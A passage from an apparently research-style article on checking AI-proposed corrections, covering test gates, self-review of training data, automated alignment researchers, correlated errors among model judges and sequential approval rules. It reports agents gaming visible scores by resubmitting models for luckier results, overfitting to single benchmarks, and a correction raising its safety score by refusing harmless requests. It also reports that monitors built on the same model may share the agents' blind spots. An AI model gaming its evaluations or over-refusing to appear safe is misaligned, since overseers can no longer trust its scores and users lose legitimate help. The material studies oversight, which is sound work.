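| Gate using the agent's own tests | 14.4 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Hidden audit | 15.8 | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Agents reached similar best scores in all three conditions, so the gates helped mainly by preserving good programs. Most of the benefit came without outside evidence, from a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the old version after a failure. This gate raised the final score by 6.2 points, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 more. Those extra 1.5 points could easily be chance, since DeepSeek scored slightly higher with its own tests (16.4) than with the hidden audit (16.2).

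The self-written gate still has a weakness that does not show up in the averages. MiniMax's own tests rejected none of its candidates, while the hidden audit rejected eight. A developer who cannot tell in advance whether an agent's tests are any good therefore has a reason to use the hidden audit. The gains from outside evidence were much larger in the first experiment, for instance from 13.4 to 30.0 for Gemini, but the unequal numbers of proposals may account for part of them.

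In Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the programs did better with the hidden audit than with no gate in nine of 12 comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without the audit. These comparisons do not include a self-written gate, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from outside evidence and how much from keeping the old version.

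### Why better reading of the same tests has a limit

The self-written gate worked fairly well on Breakout, so the agents' tests must have contained some information about which changes were harmful. The bound introduced earlier, α + β ≥ 1 − D, limits how accurate a gate can be with such information. Here α and β are the probabilities of false rejection and false acceptance, and D is the total variation distance.

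The bound follows from the definition of D. Any gate accepts a candidate when the visible evidence falls within some set of results. A harmless candidate produces a result in that set with probability 1 − α, and a harmful one does so with probability β. D is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all possible sets, so (1 − α) − β cannot exceed D, and therefore α + β ≥ 1 − D.

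Suppose the airline agent's tests report only "pass" or "fail", and that 95% of harmless prompt changes pass but so do 75% of harmful ones. D is then 0.2. A gate that accepts every pass wrongly rejects 5% of harmless changes and wrongly accepts 75% of harmful ones, for a total of 80%. If the operator instead accepts a random 59% of the passing changes, both error rates are about 44%. No rule based on these results can bring both rates below 40%.

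To do better, the operator needs evidence that more clearly distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones. A hidden test might include customers who answer "no" when the agent asks whether to cancel. If 90% of harmless changes and only 10% of harmful ones pass this test, a gate that accepts only passing changes will reject 10% of the harmless changes and accept 10% of the harmful ones.

The same bound applies to a hidden test that separates the groups poorly, because it depends on what the evidence contains, not on who controls it. In a run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden audit accepted a candidate that scored 14.2 on the audit, compared with 12.7 for the incumbent. In the final evaluation, the candidate scored 13.8 and the incumbent 17.6. The audit rejected all 19 later candidates, so the agent was left with the worse of the two accepted programs. A single wrong approval can have a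 lasting effect because the gate compares later candidates with the version it wrongly approved.

### Models that review their own training data

A developer can also apply the check earlier, to the data that will train the next version. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied this with four code-writing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote new programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the model trained on those. Such a loop could arise unplanned, because AI-written code enters public repositories that developers use to train later models.

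Song and colleagues compared outside filters and self-review with no filtering. The outside filters applied fixed rules, keeping either programs that compiled or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model kept either the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it or the quarter that it most clearly labelled "good" rather than "bad".

The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved a problem before training and after five rounds of it. The first number in each pair is for HumanEval+ and the second for MBPP+, two sets of Python problems. For each model, the last two columns show the best outside filter and the best form of self-review, judged by final HumanEval+ score.

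| Model | Before | No review | Outside filter | Self-review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their results support this only weakly. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review.

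Most of these figures come from single runs, and the scores were unstable, so differences of a few points between the kinds of review mean little. SantaCoder with self-review rose from 6.1% to 10.4% on HumanEval+ between the fourth and fifth rounds. In another test, Song and colleagues randomly reversed about 20% of the compile filter's verdicts for Qwen2.5-Coder. The model then kept 25.7% of its starting score on the original HumanEval, compared with 23.0% when the filter worked properly, but only 4.9% on MBPP, compared with 21.2%.

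In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs the compile filter accepted passed an execution check, compared with 33.4% with no review and 32.0% with self-review. But a program can compile and still give wrong answers. Among 500 programs from a first round with the filter, 12.0% ran without an error, and 76.2% stopped because a library was missing. The proposer could not influence the filter's rule, but the rule measured very little of what makes a program good.

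In all of these arrangements, the filters judged pieces of training data, and the retrained model then replaced its predecessor without being compared with it. SantaCoder, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder all scored lower on both problem sets after the first round, whichever filter they used. SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17.1% to between 7.9% and 11.0%. Testing each retrained model against the current one before replacing it could have stopped the decline at that point.

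Song and colleagues also prove when self-review has no effect. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c for a given task, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The share of c among the accepted programs is

q(c) = p(c) r(c) ÷ Σ p(c′) r(c′)

where the sum runs over all programs the model might write for the task. If r has the same value for all of them, it cancels and q(c) = p(c), so the model trains on the same mix as with no review.

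For example, suppose 60% of a model's programs are good. A reviewer that accepts 90% of good programs and 30% of bad ones raises the share of good programs among those accepted to about 82%. A reviewer that accepts 90% of both leaves the share at 60%, and so does a much stricter one that accepts only 10% of both, because neither accepts good programs at a higher rate than bad ones.

The theorem does not show that self-review will become uniform in this way. In the experiments, self-review always kept only the top quarter, so it could not approve everything, but its ranking could stop matching quality. Song and colleagues report signs of this in the good-or-bad version, where the model's ratings of its own code rose while its benchmark scores fell.

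They also show when self-review is safe. Let ε be the largest difference, for any program, between the model's chance of accepting it and an outside reviewer's. Let z₀ be the smallest share of the model's programs that the outside reviewer accepts on any task. Their result implies that the mix of programs the model accepts differs from the mix the reviewer accepts by at most ε/z₀. With ε = 0.05 and z₀ = 0.5, at most a tenth of the training mix would differ. But someone has to keep comparing the model with the outside reviewer to know that ε is still small.

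### Automated researchers with visible scores and hidden tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents proposed corrections to the weights of other models. It follows *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), in which agents searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

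The agents in the new study ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five tried to fix one of ten failures in an open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agent then saw the scores and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

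For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which one poor result lowers sharply. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If any benchmark failed to improve, the combined score was zero.

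The agents had different access to each kind of test.

| Test | What the agents could see | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Scored benchmarks | Names and scores, but no test questions | The ranking of methods |
| General ability | Verdict on the submitted model | Whether to disqualify a method |
| Held-out benchmark | That one existed, but not its name, questions or scores | Which leading method went on to further tests |
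| Petri audits | Nothing | Nothing; they served as the final test |

Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Some of these benchmarks were closely related to the scored ones, such as different games from the same collection. A less similar test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents adversarial conversations and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

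Hiding the test questions did not stop the agents from settling on methods that worked on only one benchmark, because the scores alone were enough to guide them. When Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that tested for the same failure, the changes were −11.9% and 2.0%. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their gains also barely carried over to tests they had not optimised for.

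Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better correction. Chen and colleagues tested four methods of different rank for deception, on a scale where lower is safer. The lowest-ranked method scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5, even though it had improved on every scored benchmark. The middle-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The results for prompt injection also leveled off among the highest-ranked methods. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a gate that relied on the visible scores could have let a harmful change through.

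The check on general ability was also loose. It rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the old model's on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

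A correction can also cause harm that raises its score on safety benchmarks. A model that refuses more requests will look safer on a jailbreak test, even if the requests it refuses are harmless. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score, 48.02, failed a check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.61. For the airline agent, the equivalent would be a prompt that prevents wrongful cancellations by refusing to cancel anything.

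Visible scores also gave the agents a way to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But the monitor ran on the same Claude model as the agents, and another Claude model both conducted and judged the Petri audits. These models may share blind spots, so the checks are less independent than they appear.

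In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising its score on the Petri audit itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a result on a test it had not optimised for.

### The comparison with human researchers

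Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. The study team implemented every idea, trained the model three times and used the same evaluation as for the agents' methods. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

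The researchers and the agents worked under very unequal conditions. The researchers submitted a written plan and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that method is. Chen and colleagues mention both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

In Anthropic's summary of the study, the size of the agents' advantage over human researchers depends heavily on which results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaging their final results over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. It puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

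In a better-controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and both sets of runs reached similar scores. The first idea seems to matter little once an agent can test and revise it. To find out whether agents or people are better at this work, researchers would have to give both the same evaluator and the same number of attempts.

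The comparison supports using agents to propose corrections where a good outside measure already exists. It does not show that agents can judge corrections, because the separate evaluator scored both sides.

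## Review by a second model

Chen and colleagues could score their agents' corrections because every failure came with benchmarks. Many corrections can't be scored this way. A developer who rewrites the airline agent's refund instructions, for example, may have no test of whether the new wording is better, and may ask a second language model to judge the change. The second model can catch faults that the proposer missed, but it adds little if the two tend to miss the same ones.

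### What the reviewer receives and returns

A second model needs the same material as a reviewer in a fresh conversation. To review the line "confirm before any cancellation", it needs the old and new prompts, the conversations where the fault appeared, and the results of simulated calls with each prompt. It may also receive the proposer's reason for the change.

Most experiments use a simpler setup. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, gave the reviewing model a question and an answer, told it that it was a teacher marking a student's work, and asked it to explain its analysis before writing "correct" or "incorrect". In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the model receives a question with two responses and returns "A", "B" or "tie", with its reasoning. This kind of comparison suits a gate, which has to choose between the candidate and the incumbent, but the labels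 can affect the verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine models in one test leaned towards the response labelled A, although the prompt warned them against this. An operator can ask twice, swapping the labels the second time, and accept the candidate only if it wins both times.

The stated reason for a change can also mislead a reviewer. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as appeals to authority or majority opinion. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 50.5%, for one model given appeals to authority, to 97.0%, for another given distracting text. It is therefore safer to give the reviewer the diagnosis as a claim to check, and to leave out any note that a senior engineer has already approved the change.

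The gate then needs a rule for turning verdicts into a decision. It might accept a change only if every reviewer approves, or if a majority do. If reviewers give scores, it can use the lowest one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes the lower of two judges' scores as the final score, so that neither judge can inflate it alone. The rule also has to cover verdicts that the software cannot read. Kohli replaced these with random answers, which is harmless in an experiment if they are rare, but a gate should keep the incumbent when a verdict is unreadable.

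### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of bad corrections, and the gate accepts a change only if both approve it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same corrections. Then:

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which here is the covariance of the two misses divided by the variance of each miss, p(1 − p). The covariance is the probability that both misses occur minus p², so the probability that both occur is p² + ρp(1 − p).

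If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad corrections and their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, get past both. The second reviewer then cuts false acceptances from 20% to 12%, while an operator who assumed independence would expect 4%. When the first reviewer misses a bad correction, the second also misses it 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

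Reviewers whose errors are correlated do block fewer good corrections. If each reviewer rejects 10% of good corrections, two independent reviewers together block 19% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, they block 14.5%, because they often object to the same ones.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Proponents of the method assumed that independently written programs would also fail independently.

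The original test of that assumption was Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out a shared fault. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

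The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of joint failures. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

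Separate training did not prevent shared faults. The ones Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The student with the most experience of real-time systems also made several mistakes that others made.

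Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students, that they had followed no strict method, and that 200 tests were too few. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published reports on the six programs included no statistical test of independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

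The reply is convincing on that narrow question, although the wider debate went on. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that extra versions were useless. They reported in their reply that groups of three programs deciding by vote failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million.

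Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

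Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not those that most of the voters share. Voting in groups of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but a large minority failed exactly that often, so one shared set of inputs seems to account for nearly all the failures that remained.

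A specification can lead both reviewers to make the same mistake, and so can a wrong diagnosis that an operator gives them. Using models from different companies would not remove these sources of error.

### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two models could choose the same one without having any training in common.

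A shared developer or design explained only part of the overlap. In the larger group of models, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between models with the same basic design. But agreement also rose with accuracy, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

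*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

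The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

Both studies indicate that agreement on errors grows with capability. They cover multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025, so the trend may differ for current models that review code or prompts. Better reviewers can still miss fewer bad corrections together, even if their errors are more correlated. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad corrections, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, both miss 8.8% of them. Two better reviewers who each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, both miss 6.4%. Halving the individual miss rate therefore cuts the joint rate by only about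 a quarter in this example.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Kohli measured correlated errors in a panel of nine models from seven developers. On the main task, each model had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

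effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges with this correlation would never raise the total above about 2.6.

The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with what Kohli calculated for independent judges. All figures are percentages.

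| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relation between two sentences, main set | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| More plausible of two explanations | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Better of two responses | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On the main set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because people also disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

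Asking the models to reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.456, and changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Using models from different developers helped very little. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60.

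Other panels show the same loss, to different degrees. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. The difference between same-family and cross-family correlations was larger there (0.53 versus 0.34), perhaps because some judges in a family differed mainly in their prompts. That panel also did better than each of its members, which Kohli's mostly did not. To use the best judge instead of a panel, an operator would need a set of cases with known answers to identify it.

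### Checking within and across model families

Kohli's judges all assessed work they had not produced. Lu and colleagues examined how a reviewer's relation to the model that did the work affects the result. They had 37 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine sets and judge the solutions. A model could judge its own solutions (self-verification), those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families.

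They measured the benefit by imagining that a solver keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The reviewer in the earlier example raised the share of good programs from 60% to about 82%, so its gain is about 22 points. A reviewer that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however accurate the solver is. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of solver and reviewer, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the actual improvement well.

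Verifier gain does not count false rejections, which is a weakness when it is used to evaluate the review of corrections. In the same example, a reviewer that accepts 10% of good corrections and 1% of bad ones would have a gain of 34 points, yet it would block nine good corrections in ten. False rejections matter more when each one leaves a fault in a system that is in use than when a model can produce another answer in seconds.

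Gains were smallest for self-verification, larger within a family and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from models in other families. Lu and colleagues also measured the similarity between each pair of models' written solutions. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own, even when the two models came from different families.

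Self-verification brought almost no gain for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families.

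Part of the advantage of checking across families may come from the choice of solvers. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, while the answers it checks from other families include many from weak solvers, whose scores have more room to rise. The family labels are also imprecise. The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained, so some pairs counted as unrelated have a common origin, which could hide some of the benefit of a truly different reviewer. Similarity between the solver's and reviewer's solutions is a better guide than the family name, because more similar solutions lead to more false acceptances.

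### Favouring work from the same family

A reviewer can also rate a related model's work too highly, which extends the self-attribution bias described earlier to a whole model family. If a GPT model rates patches by GPT models above all others, the patches may actually be better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares how different judges rate the same work. Every family tested gave its own members more support than other judges did. About 61% of the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how predictable each text was to the judge, so much of it seems to be a preference for familiar writing.

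Other measurements are less uniform:

- In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges chose their own family's work 3.8 and 2.6 points more often than other judges did, while a Qwen judge chose its family's work 2.8 points less often.
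- In the study of circuit explainers, GPT-5.4 gave descriptions written by GPT-5.4 an average of 0.48, and a Gemini judge gave the same descriptions 0.58.

Favouritism therefore depends on the judge and the task, and an operator has to measure it for the models in use.

*Great Models Think Alike* shows that a judge can favour similar models even outside its own family. Nine judges marked answers by 39 models without seeing the correct ones. After the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy, models more similar to a judge still tended to get higher marks from it, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A judge without the correct answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would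 have given the same answer itself.

### A weaker reviewer or a more similar one

An operator may have to choose between a strong reviewer that resembles the existing one and a weaker reviewer that differs from it. When the two miss rates differ, the formula becomes:

probability that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the existing reviewer misses 20% of bad corrections. If the operator adds a strong reviewer that misses 10%, and the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, together they miss 9.2%. If the operator instead adds a weaker reviewer that misses 30%, but the correlation is only 0.1, together they miss 7.8%. The weaker reviewer is the better addition as long as the correlation stays below about 0.17. The correlations between Kohli's judges ran from 0.16 to 0.60, so a reviewer with so low a correlation would be rare. The operator could also use the strong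 reviewer alone and miss 10%, only slightly more than the strong pair.

*Great Models Think Alike* also shows that weak models can help train stronger ones. Strong models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two made different mistakes. After allowing for the difference in accuracy, the correlation between the models' similarity and the gain was −0.35. The experiments did not test reviewing, so they support the choice of a weaker reviewer only indirectly.

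The decision rule matters as much as the choice of model. If both reviewers must approve, a weak reviewer can block good corrections, but it cannot get a bad correction accepted when the strong reviewer would reject it. In a majority vote, weak reviewers can overrule the strongest one. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals improved accuracy.

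*Chain-of-Models* reports that the best second reviewer depends on the kind of error. When appeals to authority had biased a Qwen model's answers, a second check by a model from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. A check by GPT-4o did better on three of the four biases tested.

### When to run the change instead

Lu and colleagues found that review helped most where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with questions of fact, because a reviewer without the relevant knowledge cannot check the answer. Predicting what a new prompt will do is closer to a question of fact. Wang and Qi, for example, discovered the side effects of their prompt edits only when they ran the agent. Where a program can test the result directly, as it can for a completed Sudoku grid or a booking database, that test is better evidence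 than either reviewer's assessment.

Running a change tests only the cases that somebody chose. One fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused 607 failures in a million inputs, and 200 random tests would miss a fault that rare about 89% of the time. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

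A reviewer that reads the change can suggest cases to run, such as a customer who answers "no" when the airline agent asks for confirmation. A false alarm then adds one test and does not block a good correction.

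## Approving many changes in a row

A gate that works well on single changes can still let a system get worse over a long series of them. For example, an audit like the one Guo and colleagues built, with a slack of 10%, would pass ten changes in a row that each lower a program's score by 9%, leaving the program with 39% of its original score. Repetition also gives useless changes more chances to pass by luck, and a proposer that keeps receiving results gradually learns what scores well on the tests.

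Medical statisticians have worked on this problem longer than AI developers have. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies diagnostic software that its manufacturer updates under a plan agreed with the regulator in advance. The paper treats the updates as a sequence of statistical tests and allows the manufacturer to propose any change, including harmful ones.

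### Acceptable updates and bio-creep

A superiority test looks for evidence that a new version is better than the old one. A non-inferiority test looks for evidence that it is not worse by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Feng and colleagues combine the two, because software usually has to do well on several measures. For a diagnostic program these might be sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. With a margin of ε, an update is acceptable if

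new score ≥ old score − ε on every measure, and new score > old score on at least one.

The margin is needed because many good changes improve one measure and leave another unchanged, and no amount of data can prove that a difference is exactly zero. A gate without a margin would block most of these changes.

But the margin also opens a gap. If version B is an acceptable update to A, and C is an acceptable update to B, C may still be an unacceptable update to A. Feng and colleagues built a simulation on this gap. The margin is 0.05, and each proposed change loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Every change is acceptable compared with the version before it. If both measures start at 0.80 and the gate approves every change, the scores are:

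| Changes approved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each pair of changes lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after 20 approvals both are down by 0.125, two and a half times the margin. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where the same thing can happen if researchers test each new drug only against the latest one to pass.

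The decline can happen without anyone intending it. A manufacturer might simplify its software in small steps, or repeatedly fit it too closely to the training data. An airline agent could also decline if it alternately trims its prompt for speed and adds cautious wording.

### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues compared five approval policies with a version that never changes:

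- Approve everything.
- Test each candidate against the last approved version, at the 5% level.
- Test each candidate against the first version, at the 5% level.
- Test each candidate against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals in a window of time. They call this policy BAC, for "bad approval count".
- Do the same, but allow more testing after the software has provably improved. This is BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios".

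Comparing each change with the last version allows the drift in the table, but using the first version instead stops it at the second change, because that change leaves both measures below their starting values. However, this policy protects only the starting level. Suppose good updates have raised both measures from 0.70 to 0.80. A candidate that scores 0.71 and 0.66 would still be an acceptable update to the first version, and approving it would undo nearly all the progress.

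Comparing each new version with every previously approved version handles both cases. If the tests make no errors, no measure can fall more than one margin below the best value any approved version reached.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

The tests do make errors, though, and these add up even if the gate demands strict improvement every time. At the 5% level, a useless change has a 5% chance of passing. If a proposer submits 20 useless changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

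1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If each test has a 5% chance of approving a worthless change, an agent whose ideas are all worthless will probably get one installed within 20 attempts. To bring the overall chance down to 5%, the operator could limit each test's chance of error to 0.25%. That requires knowing in advance how many changes there will be, and an agent that corrects itself has no fixed number.

### How an error budget works

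BAC spreads its errors over time in another way. In the simulations it worked as follows.

1. A new candidate gets a maximum waiting time. New patient data arrive at each step, and the gate may look at the results several times before the wait ends. The candidate's error level covers all of these looks together.
2. The gate compares the candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It also prepares comparisons with earlier candidates still under test, since one of them may win approval in the meantime.
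3. The candidate takes effect only if it passes every comparison with an approved version.
4. Each new candidate's error level comes out of a shared budget. The levels charged to any window of 15 steps may add up to at most 0.2.
5. When a test is old enough to leave the window, the budget it used becomes available again.

However many earlier versions step 2 compares a candidate with, the chance that a bad candidate gets through is no higher than the level of a single test. A bad candidate is unacceptable compared with at least one of those versions, and it can get through only by wrongly passing that comparison.

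The budget guarantees that the expected number of bad approvals in any window is at most 0.2, so the chance of one or more is at most 20%. This limit applies to each window, not to the system's lifetime, so over 150 steps, or ten windows, the expected number could reach 2. A longer window gives stronger protection but leaves less of the budget for each test, and with an infinite window the gate never recovers the budget it uses. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the symbol α for a test's error level.

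This policy approves changes more slowly. If one candidate arrives at each step and all get equal shares, each has an error level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simpler policies, so a good change needs more data to pass.

BABR recovers some of that speed. When a version proves superior to the last benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark and the budget grows. Feng and colleagues tie this increase to new benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable updates to each other.

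### What the simulations found

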